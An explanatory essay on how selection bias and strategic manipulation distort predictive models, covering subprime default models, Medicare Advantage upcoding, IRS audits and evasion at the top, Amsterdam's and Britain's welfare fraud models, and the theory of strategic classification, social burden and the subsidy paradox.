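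A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to find out things that no form records. Uday Rajan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* (University of Michigan, 2009) gives examples such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether she has large expenses coming. Economists call this soft information. Investors can check hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

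Rajan and colleagues describe the lender's choice in a small model:

1. The lender sees the applicant's hard information, x, for free.
2. It can pay a cost c to learn soft information, y, which helps to separate good borrowers from bad ones with the same x.
3. It makes the loan at an interest rate r, or refuses.
4. With probability α it sells the loan to an investor, who sees x and r but not y.

If investors paid a price that assumed careful screening, a lender that sold most of its loans could skip the screening, save c, and still get that price for bad loans. Investors expect this and pay less. Once the price no longer depends on screening, a lender with a high α has no reason to screen.

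The model also implies that some good borrowers are worse off. A lender that screens people with mediocre records can find the safest and offer them a low rate. A lender that does not screen offers everyone with that record the same higher rate. The safest applicants turn it down, and those who remain are riskier than their records suggest.

Interest rates changed as this account predicts. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime home-purchase loans in 1997, and 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially borrowers with low scores, for whom soft information had mattered most.

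To see how this affected predictions, the researchers fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still kept most of the loans they made. The model predicted default within two years from features including the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented her income. The researchers then applied the model, unchanged, to later loans.

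| Year of loan | Default rate predicted by the model | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Borrowers appeared to be getting safer because their average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2005. This helps to explain why the predicted rate fell while the actual rate rose.

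The model underpredicted default most for borrowers with low credit scores and for those who borrowed a large share of the value of the house. "Low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income and sometimes none of assets, made up about a quarter of the sample in 1997 and 44% in 2006. Even when the researchers refitted separate models each year on all earlier loans, the models underpredicted default by 20.1 percentage points among low-documentation loans from 2006, compared with 9.8 points among fully documented ones. Applicants for low-documentation loans could overstate their income without forging a payslip, because the lender did not ask for one.

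Falling house prices explain only part of the error. Even when the model was refitted every year, its average error was 8.3 points for loans from 2005 and 15.1 for loans from 2006. The researchers then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The errors fell to 4.9 and 6.1 points, roughly half their earlier size. The model had also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, before national prices fell. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults in 1999, then did the same for 2000 with one more year of data. The errors were about one point, too small to distinguish from zero.

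The model's errors might instead have arisen because borrowers had inflated their credit scores. Those scores should then have dropped soon after the borrowers got their loans. Rajan and colleagues found such drops more often among people with high scores, whereas the model's errors were largest for people with low ones. Evidence from Hu, Huang and Simonov suggests that some buyers did game their scores in these years, but gaming fits the pattern of errors less well than a loss of screening does. Securitisation cannot be the only reason default models fail, though, because they have also failed in periods when private investors bought almost no mortgages.

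The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), puts more blame on lenders. It argues that they had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the facts they reported to investors, even when unreported facts were unfavourable. Such a lender manipulates which borrowers get loans without altering their records.

The credit industry was slow to adjust. Standard & Poor's, a credit-rating agency, raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%, but only in November 2007. Investors in the safest mortgage bonds relied on a cushion of riskier bonds to absorb the first losses. In pools of loans from 2005 and 2006 in which at least 30% were low-documentation, Rajan and colleagues found no sign that those with larger prediction errors had larger cushions.

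The training data in this case were accurate, but they described people who had passed a screening that later borrowers did not face. The model therefore underestimated the risk of later borrowers with weak records, and some of them got loans they could not repay. Rajan and colleagues measured the errors by credit score, loan-to-value ratio and paperwork. A racial group with more low scores would have had more of its members in the part of the market where the model did worst, but this is an inference that they did not measure.

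### Extra diagnoses in private Medicare plans

American health insurers have a reason to make their customers look sicker in their records. Medicare is the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose the traditional programme, where the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or a private plan under Medicare Advantage. In 2025 about 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible, were in private plans.

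The government pays each plan a fixed amount per member and raises it for members with higher risk scores. A risk score is a prediction of a member's medical spending based on age, diagnoses and other facts. Without this adjustment, insurers would profit from attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones, but the adjustment also means that they earn more from a member with more recorded diagnoses.

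Analysts fit the formula to enrollees in the traditional programme, so the insurers' records never enter the training data. *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*, from the trade outlet Becker's, reports that the current version relates those enrollees' diagnoses in 2018 to their spending in 2019. The error arises when CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, applies the formula to records that insurers produce under a different incentive.

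Suppose doctors in the traditional programme record a certain heart condition mostly in patients ill enough to need treatment, and the formula estimates that the condition adds $2,000 a year to spending. A private plan that searches its members' files and also records the mild cases would receive $2,000 for each one, although mild cases cost much less. The plan would be overpaid even if every diagnosis were correct.

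Researchers cannot observe the same person in traditional Medicare and a private plan at once, so Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, looked at whole counties. Moving from traditional Medicare to a private plan does not change people's health, so it should not change the average risk score of all Medicare members in the county. But the average rose where private plans gained members. Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The gap was larger where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation, which suggests that insurers find it hard to get independent doctors to record more diagnoses.

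The latest official estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress. Its *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that risk scores for people in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 than for similar people in the traditional programme. CMS cuts every plan's scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). This excess will cost $22 billion in 2026.

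MedPAC puts the total overpayment to private plans at $76 billion, or 14% more than the same people would cost in the traditional programme. Of this, $57 billion arises because people who spend less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Insurers can gain from this without adding any diagnoses to patients' records.

Estimates of the coding effect have changed a great deal. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) put the yearly cost at more than $2 billion when far fewer people were in private plans. MedPAC has lowered its estimate of the total overpayment in 2025 from 20% to 17%, almost entirely because it now estimates a smaller effect from coding. The industry disputes even the lower figures. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, a group that supports private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders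 that puts the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%.

MedPAC does not claim that all the extra diagnoses are false. Some plans document illness more thoroughly than doctors in traditional Medicare do, and some submit fraudulent diagnoses, but the available data are often not enough to tell the two apart. Both affect the payment formula in the same way, by raising the member's score without any change in the member's health.

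For people with kidney failure, whether insurers can raise their payments by recording more diagnoses depends on the stage of treatment. For patients on dialysis, the payment formula counts diagnoses, and MedPAC estimates that coding raises plans' scores by 9%. For the first months after a kidney transplant, the formula uses no diagnoses, so insurers cannot raise the payment this way.

CMS has tried to make the main formula less sensitive to coding. MedPAC estimates that a version phased in from 2024 to 2026 reduced the gap by 2.9 percentage points a year. CMS's *CY 2027 Rate Announcement* also excludes most diagnoses that insurers add from a patient's chart without linking them to a particular service, with an exception for people who switch insurers.

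The uniform 5.9% cut affects insurers unequally. In 2024, eight organisations had risk scores more than 20% above the level in the traditional programme. But 16% of private-plan members belonged to plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, so their scores ended up too low. Insurers that code heavily can afford more generous extra benefits, such as dental care or lower charges, and attract more members. MedPAC measured these differences between insurers, but its coding estimates do not show whether members of the plans that gain tend to be richer or poorer, or to come from one ethnic group more than another.

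MedPAC estimates that total overpayments to private plans, less than a third of which come from coding, will add about $175 to each Medicare member's premiums in 2026. Members of the traditional programme pay this too, but do not get the extra benefits that private plans offer.

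## Hidden conduct and biased labels in tax audits and benefit fraud checks

In most of the cases so far, people or their intermediaries changed the features in a record. In fraud checks, the labels are also unreliable. Nobody has a complete list of people who evade tax or commit benefit fraud, so agencies train their models on cases that their own investigators opened and proved. The training data therefore labels someone who hides income well enough as honest.

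Three things must happen before a person appears in those data as an offender. She must break a rule, the agency must pick her case, and the investigator must find the offence. So for any group of people:

share recorded as offenders = share who offend × share of offenders checked × share of checked offenders found

A tax or benefits agency wants to know what share of people break the rules, but its records give only the share it has caught. That figure is the share of people who break the rules, multiplied by the share of rule-breakers the agency investigates and the share of those investigated whose violations it finds. The agency's choice of cases determines which rule-breakers are investigated. Fewer violations are found when people hide them well, and detection also depends on the agency, because investigators mostly find what they look for.

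### Two groups that cheat equally

Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 members each, and 1,000 people in each group cheat. The cheats in A hide it better, perhaps because they can pay an adviser. The agency checks 1,000 people from each group at random, so each sample contains about 100 cheats. Inspectors find 30 in A's sample and 80 in B's.

The checks therefore find cheating among 3% of A and 8% of B, when the true figure is 10% in both. A model trained on them will rate members of B as nearly three times as risky as members of A. If the agency next checks the 1,000 people with the highest predicted risk, all of them will be from B. Testing the model on new checks won't reveal the problem, because the inspectors will again miss more of the cheating in A. Of the 970 people they cleared in A, 70 were cheating (7.2%), compared with 20 of the 920 they cleared in B (2.2%).

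The cost of checking can distort the records even when nobody hides anything. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, 10% of whom cheat, and inspectors catch every cheat they check. A check costs ten times as much in A, so the agency makes 100 checks there and 1,000 in B, finding 10 cheats in A and 100 in B. If analysts train a model only on the people checked, the cheating rate in their data will be the correct 10% for both groups. If they also include unchecked people and count them as honest, the recorded rates will be 0.1% in A and 1% in B.

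Lenders have a similar gap in their records. They learn whether applicants repay only if they accept them, so their records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent gap in tax records the selective labels problem.

The error can go in either direction. The subprime default models that Rajan and colleagues studied underestimated risk because they had learned from more carefully screened borrowers. Selection bias alone can explain that mistake, without any manipulation by borrowers. A lender can reduce the bias by accepting a few applicants at random, as tax authorities do when they audit some returns at random. But in the example above, the agency's records were wrong even though it chose its cases at random.

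### What random audits missed at the top

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studies 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, and counts honest mistakes as evasion. Auditors found that people had failed to report 4% of all true income. The rate was 4% to 5% across most of the income distribution, but only 0.6% among the top 0.01% of earners. A model trained on these audits would learn that the richest taxpayers were the most compliant.

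Random audits implied that the top 0.01% had evaded less than 0.05% of the tax they owed, but other IRS records contradict this. The agency also audits taxpayers it suspects, and between 2007 and 2013 these targeted audits covered an average of 17% of the group each year. They alone found $967 million a year in unpaid tax, or 1.2% of what the whole group owed. Sampling error could account for the difference, but only if almost nobody outside the 17% evaded any tax. If the targeted audits had found half of the group's evasion, the random audits should have shown about 2.4%, and the researchers can rule out with high confidence that sampling error explains a gap that large.

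Foreign bank accounts explain part of the shortfall. In 2008 the government began a crackdown on hidden accounts, and tens of thousands of people came forward. The researchers matched tax returns to 50,020 members of the disclosure programme and to 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Auditors conducting random audits had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 programme members before they came forward, and had flagged fewer than five.

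That comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, because anyone they had caught would have had nothing left to disclose. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on one of the two lists, far more than the random audits detected. Many of these accounts were probably very hard to find. In 78% of 178 prosecuted cases, the owner held the money through at least one shell company or trust, although prosecutors probably picked the more serious cases.

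A second part of the shortfall comes from businesses such as partnerships and "S corporations", which pay no corporate income tax. Their owners report the profits on their own returns, and the highest earners receive about 45% of their reported income through such firms. When the IRS randomly audited owners, auditors rarely examined the firm's own tax return. They found that owners had left out 4.6% of this income, compared with 36.7% for people who ran a business in their own name, whose accounts the auditors did examine. Separate random audits of 4,515 S corporations, for 2003 and 2004, found that the firms had under-reported their net income by 19.5%.

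Even the S corporation audits may have missed a lot of underreporting among the highest earners. They found that large firms with owners in the top 0.1% underreported only about 5% of their income. But high earners who owned large firms were especially likely to use "micro-captive" insurance, in which a business deducts payments to an offshore insurer that its owner also owns. An internal IRS review found that most of the disclosed arrangements were abusive.

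The IRS corrects its estimates for what auditors miss by comparing auditors. It assumes that the best auditors find everything and estimates what the others would have found if they were as good. This works for offences that a skilled auditor can find, but it cannot account for offshore accounts that almost no auditor finds.

Guyton and colleagues therefore added estimates of the missing income. Based on random audits alone, the top 1% account for an estimated 11.4% of unreported income. With offshore accounts and business income added, the researchers' preferred estimate is 33%, with a range from 20.7% under cautious assumptions to 44.2% under bold ones. The range is wide because nobody has a random sample of tax returns in which auditors found all of this income. The estimates cover audits from 2006 to 2013, and the IRS may have improved its methods since.

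### Why hiding pays more at the top

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. Suppose a shell company costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance of being caught from 12% to 2%. Anyone caught must pay the evaded tax plus an equal penalty. The company therefore saves someone who evades T dollars of tax an average of 10% × 2T, or 0.2T, so it is worth buying only if T is above $50,000. If everyone evades tax worth 4% of their income, only people who earn more than $1.25 million will buy one.

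The numbers here are invented, but the argument holds whenever the share of income people want to evade does not shrink towards zero as they get richer. Auditing the richest people more often makes hiding income even more attractive to them if those audits can't detect what is hidden.

The model fits offshore accounts better than business income. Auditors missed much of the business income because their procedures seldom had them examine the firms' accounts, and because complicated firms take time and expertise to examine. In the researchers' preferred estimate for 2007, taxpayers failed to report about $60 billion of offshore income and $130 billion of business income. So perhaps a third of the missing income was well hidden, and most of the rest was where auditors did not look. This split is rough, since some owners may choose complicated firms because they are hard to audit. The IRS also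 audited over 80% fewer of these firms in 2019 than in 2011, when the rate was already low.

### Race and the choice of what to look for

Elzayn and colleagues studied 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They measured the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways.

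One method counts a person with a 60% probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of a non-Black one. This understates the racial gap in audit rates, because Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability. This overstates the gap, because people with a higher estimated probability face more audits even when they are of the same race. The researchers checked both claims on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voter files, in which people state their own race.

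The first method gives an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. Taking the two methods' estimates as lower and upper bounds, the researchers conclude that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment to workers on low and middle incomes that is larger for families with children. The IRS audited 1.45% of people who claimed it and 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. About 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%.

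Black claimants also faced more audits than others who had underpaid by similar amounts. To find out why, the researchers simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, using the claimants in the random audits of 2010 to 2014, whose errors were known. Each rule selected 1.45% of these claimants.

| Who the IRS audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
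| Claimants it actually chose for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest credit overclaims, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest credit overclaims, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest underpayments of any kind, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest underpayments of any kind, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the aim is to find all unpaid tax rather than wrongly claimed credits. The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looked for wrongly claimed credits. Black claimants made more errors about children, with at least one ineligible dependant on 26.6% of returns, compared with 16.3% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues did not study the reasons, but they suggest that family structure plays a part, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child.

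The largest underpayments come from people with business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. These people are disproportionately non-Black. Their underpayments can be larger because the amount anyone can overclaim in credits is limited, while the amount of business income they can leave out is not.

The first kind of audit is also cheaper. The IRS can check a child's eligibility by post, and it spends an average of $23.09 auditing a claimant without substantial business income, against $369.70 for one with it. Choosing audits by total underpayment instead would raise the share that fall on claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make audits of claimants nearly ten times as expensive. The extra tax found is estimated to exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

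Targeting overclaimed credits would create a gap of about 1.1 percentage points between the audit rates of Black and other claimants even if the IRS knew every overclaim in advance. The actual gap is about 2 points, and prediction errors may explain some of the difference. For instance, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father is missing from these records for 53.6% of the children that Black claimants list, compared with 36.9% for other claimants, so the records are probably less useful for confirming valid claims by Black fathers.

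Some labels may also be wrong because taxpayers do not answer letters from the IRS. In its cheapest audits, the agency cancels a credit because the taxpayer has not replied. Failing to reply does not prove that the claim was false, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. A model trained on such cases would count some eligible families as offenders, which is the opposite of counting someone with a hidden Swiss account as honest. Elzayn and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their own models on random audits.

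Concealment therefore explains little of the racial gap directly. The evasion that random audits are known to miss is concentrated among people with incomes far above those of people who claim the credit, although researchers know less about cash wages. Concealment may contribute indirectly. In another model, Guyton and colleagues show that it makes recovering money from the rich more expensive. An agency with a fixed budget should then audit fewer rich people and, if the effect is strong enough, more poor people. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the gap that Elzayn and colleagues found.

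### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Cities and governments have also trained models on past benefit checks. The City of Amsterdam describes one such model, Smart Check, in the Dutch register of public algorithms. Smart Check used 15 facts about an application for social assistance to decide whether someone should investigate it. The city trained it on earlier applications and whether each had needed further investigation. It piloted the model on live applications from April to July 2023, and a member of staff checked the model's choices.

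A label of this kind depends on what officials did in the past. If they had checked applicants from some groups more closely, they would have found more problems in those groups, and the model would have learned to rate them as higher risk. This can happen even if no applicant hid anything.

The city tested the model for bias before the pilot, found some, and revised it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by three newsrooms, some bias remained in the pilot, including against women, and the city scrapped the system. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post (Mark), adds that the earlier bias was against migrants and men, and that the later bias also affected Dutch nationals. If that is right, selection and the city's own corrections, which included giving some training cases more weight, explain the result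 better than concealment does, since there is no obvious reason why men would suddenly have become better at hiding fraud than women.

Amsterdam was unusually open about the trial and gave reporters the code and documents they asked for. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts Amsterdam with Rotterdam, which had never tested its model for bias against vulnerable groups, and with France's social security agency, which had never audited its model for bias.

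In 2026, people still disagreed about whether Dutch authorities should use such models at all. In an interview that April, published in Cursor as *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts thought it almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely, partly because people can only really establish it after it has happened. She suggested preventing fraud might work better than detecting it.

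### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still uses a model of this type to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which reports the findings of the National Audit Office, says that DWP began using the model in 2021–22 and trained it on past claims and fraud referrals. A caseworker reviews each request that the model marks as high risk. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people scored at around a million a year.

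In February 2024 DWP compared how the model treated different groups, and campaigners later obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in both the model's referrals and the outcomes.

A gap in referrals can mean that one group commits more fraud, that its fraud is easier to prove, or that staff used to refer its members more often. Past referrals seem the most likely source of the gap here, because they formed part of the training data and there is no published evidence that some groups hid fraud better than others. To tell these explanations apart, DWP would need to know what investigators find among people the model rates as low risk.

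DWP may have some of that information. According to its public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, which is meant to reduce human bias. If DWP picks the control group at random, it will learn about fraud that the model overlooks, but not about fraud that caseworkers cannot detect.

After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its analyses of bias. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), which covers 2024–25, describes the statistical analysis as experimental. DWP weighs any disparity against the scale of the fraud, the safeguards, and how long referred claimants wait for their money, so it does not conclude from a measured gap alone that the model is unfair.

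The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination in the processing of advances and closed the matter without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026).

DWP has also piloted models that look for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings and savings, and for errors in housing claims. Big Brother Watch reports disparities in pilot tools too. Concealment could matter more in these models than in the advances model, because a claimant may be able to hide cash earnings more easily than money in a British bank account. If so, DWP's records of offenders will include too many people whose money was easy to trace.

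## How unequal costs of manipulation become unequal errors

Nobody can count all the mistakes in real records, because nobody knows who hid income or who would have repaid a loan they never got. In a mathematical model, the builder chooses the true scores and can therefore check every decision against them.

In the earlier example of two equal groups of applicants, A and B, true scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and applicants are qualified from 0.5 upwards. Acceptance is worth 1, and each unit of extra score costs 5 in A and 10 in B, so members of A will raise their scores by up to 0.2 and members of B by up to 0.1. An institution that knows these costs can do better than the naive threshold of 0.5, but it cannot avoid all mistakes, and the remaining ones favour A.

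### One threshold for two groups

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu and colleagues begin with an institution that faces only one group. Write τ for the true score at which people become qualified, and c(x) for the total cost of climbing from zero to a score of x, so that moving from x to y costs c(y) − c(x). Someone who only just qualifies starts at τ and will spend up to 1. The highest score she can show is therefore the one with a total cost of c(τ) + 1. If the institution puts its threshold exactly there, every qualified person can reach it and no unqualified person will pay enough to do so. The perfect thresholds for the two groups are

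σ_A = c_A⁻¹(c_A(τ_A) + 1)

σ_B = c_B⁻¹(c_B(τ_B) + 1)

where c⁻¹ converts a total cost back into a score. When every unit of score costs the same amount k, the formula shortens to σ = τ + 1/k. This gives 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7 for A and 0.5 + 1/10 = 0.6 for B.

The institution has to use one threshold for both groups. Someone who shows a score of 0.65 may be a member of A who started at 0.45 or a member of B who started at 0.55. The table gives the results for five thresholds, with errors as a share of the whole group.

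| Threshold | A accepted | B accepted | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 60% | 20% false positives | 10% false positives |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50% | 10% false positives | none |
| 0.65 | 55% | 45% | 5% false positives | 5% false negatives |
| 0.7 | 50% | 40% | none | 10% false negatives |
| 0.75 | 45% | 35% | 5% false negatives | 15% false negatives |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 keeps out unqualified people from both groups and rejects nobody who is qualified, so an institution that cares about accuracy has no reason to stop below 0.6. It has no reason to go above 0.7 either, because it would then reject qualified members of both groups. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any rising cost functions, every sensible threshold lies between σ_B and σ_A, provided that a given increase never costs less in B than in A. Within that range the institution can wrongly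 accept only members of A and wrongly reject only members of B.

The acceptance gap is 10 points in every row of the table. At a threshold t, the institution accepts members of A with true scores of at least t − 0.2 and members of B with true scores of at least t − 0.1. Moving the threshold changes who suffers or benefits from the mistakes, but not this difference of 0.1.

Between 0.6 and 0.7 the total number of errors also stays the same, at 5% of all applicants, so the institution's choice depends on which mistake it considers worse. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer would choose 0.7, and would wrongly reject qualified members of B. A university that would rather admit a weak student than reject a strong one would choose 0.6, and would wrongly accept unqualified members of A.

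The tie in total errors arises because each extra point of score costs the same. If each further point costs more than the last, people can raise high scores by less, so the difference between how far A and B can raise theirs is smaller at high scores. Hu and colleagues show that the institution then picks the strictest sensible threshold, σ_A, and that it picks the most lenient one, σ_B, if each further point costs less than the last. Both results assume that the groups are of equal size, scores are evenly spread, B's costs are a fixed multiple of A's, and the institution weighs both kinds of error equally.

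Real rules use many features, and applicants can choose which to change. In the version of the model with several features, an applicant changes the one that adds the most points per unit of cost. If a credit line adds 2 points and costs 1, while a year of extra account history adds 3 points and costs 3, she opens credit lines. Members of A and B may change different features, but the errors are in the same direction as with a single feature.

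Thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B would remove every error. The model does not allow separate thresholds, and in practice they are hardest to use when the groups are defined by a legally protected characteristic.

### The cost of getting in

At a threshold of 0.6 the institution accepts every qualified member of both groups, but some of them have to pay to get in. Milli and colleagues measure this with social burden, the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted. For a rule f it is

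burden(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

The minimum is over all records x′ that the rule accepts, so it is the lowest manipulation cost at which a person with true record x can be accepted. The average includes only qualified people (y = 1).

At a threshold of 0.6, the qualified people who fall short have true scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and make up a fifth of all qualified people. They need 0.05 more on average, which costs 0.25 in A and 0.50 in B. The other four-fifths have no cost, so the social burden is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. At 0.7, two-fifths fall short, by 0.1 on average, and the burden is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. In this example the burden equals k(t − 0.5)², so doubling the distance between the threshold and the true cutoff quadruples the burden.

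Members of B actually spend only 0.1 of the group's 0.4, and those who do are qualified people with true scores between 0.6 and 0.7. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues explain that the measure also counts the hypothetical cost that keeps a qualified person out. The other 0.3 is what it would have cost qualified members with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6, who give up because they would have to spend more than acceptance is worth.

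When the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of scores and any given increase in score costs B κ times as much as A, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times A's burden. Here κ is 2, so the gap is 0.05 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.2 at 0.7. An institution that raises its threshold to guard against manipulation also widens this gap.

That last result depends partly on the measure. Milli and colleagues also consider the average net benefit to qualified people, which is the value of acceptance minus what they spend. A gap remains on this measure, but it need not grow as the threshold rises, because a person who gives up loses only the value of acceptance, however high the threshold is. Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because it does not assume that people respond optimally, which they doubt.

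The example also satisfies equal opportunity at a threshold of 0.6, since every qualified applicant is accepted, yet qualified members of B bear twice the burden of those in A. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the same point about recourse, meaning the changes that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Equal acceptance rates among the qualified do not guarantee a small gap in burden. Error-free decisions do not guarantee one either. Separate thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B produce no errors, but the burden is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the group that finds manipulation easier bears the larger total burden.

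Unfairness can also arise within a group. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that any fixed threshold gives some nearly identical people different outcomes once they respond to it. With a threshold of 0.6, a member of B with a true score of 0.50 can just get accepted, but one with 0.49 cannot.

### Accuracy against burden

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a single group, an institution cannot improve on the naive rule's accuracy without increasing social burden. They assume that changing a record has a cost if it makes the person look more likely to be qualified, and no cost if it makes her look less likely. Under this assumption, as the threshold rises, accuracy increases to a peak and then declines, while the burden never falls. In group A alone, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts errors from 20% to zero and raises the burden from zero to 0.2.

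They argue that institutions should often choose a point between these extremes. One of their examples is an aid agency that uses a model to allocate help after a disaster. The qualified people are those in need, and they may find it very hard to change their records, which favours a low threshold. But every payment to someone who games the system uses up scarce money, which favours a higher one.

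The choice of threshold can be easier with two groups. In the example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts errors from 15% of all applicants to 5%. Raising it again to 0.7 leaves the total at 5% and quadruples the burden on both groups. An institution that weighs both kinds of error equally therefore loses no accuracy by stopping at 0.6, but it has a reason to stop there only if it cares about the burden.

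Newer experiments suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and burden is weak in practice. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), models trained on real data imposed very different burdens even when their accuracy was similar. The burden tended to be highest at middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate models. These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns costs of a particular form, but they mean that an institution can often find a less burdensome model by comparing several that are about equally accurate.

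Even if manipulation costs both groups the same, B can bear a higher burden when the features make its qualified members look less qualified. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical mistakes in job applications. Careful non-native speakers make mistakes just as careless applicants do, so qualified non-native speakers start further from the threshold.

Milli and colleagues found that, in the 301,536 American credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They then assumed a fixed cost for each extra point and computed the gap in burden between the two groups at every threshold. The gap grew as the threshold rose, and faster when they assumed that points cost Black borrowers more. Because the scores are real but the costs are assumed, the exercise shows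 the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Why a subsidy can hurt the group that gets it

Since the errors come from unequal costs, the institution could try to reduce them by lowering B's costs. Suppose it pays half of whatever members of B spend on raising their scores. A unit of score now costs them 5, the same as in A, so they too can raise their scores by up to 0.2. The table shows the errors and the average net gain per person, which is the share of the group that gets in minus its members' average spending.

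| Rule | Errors | Net gain, A | Net gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.6, no subsidy | 10% of A wrongly accepted | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Threshold 0.6, subsidy | 10% of each group wrongly accepted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Threshold 0.7, subsidy | none | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Threshold 0.7, no subsidy | 10% of B wrongly rejected | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Suppose the institution starts with a threshold of 0.6. If it pays the subsidy and keeps that threshold, B gains, but the institution's errors double because unqualified members of B now get in as well as those of A. It can avoid this by raising the threshold to 0.7, which now separates qualified from unqualified applicants perfectly in both groups. A member of B with a true score of 0.55 used to spend 0.50 to get in. She now spends 0.75, even with the institution paying another 0.75. Unqualified members of A lose their places, and qualified members of A pay more.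 No applicant is better off than before the subsidy. The institution gains as long as a wrong acceptance costs it more than acceptance is worth to an applicant.

Hu and colleagues prove that this subsidy paradox can occur. It depends on the institution's initial threshold and on whether the institution changes it. If the threshold had already been 0.7, the subsidy would have helped B and left A unaffected.

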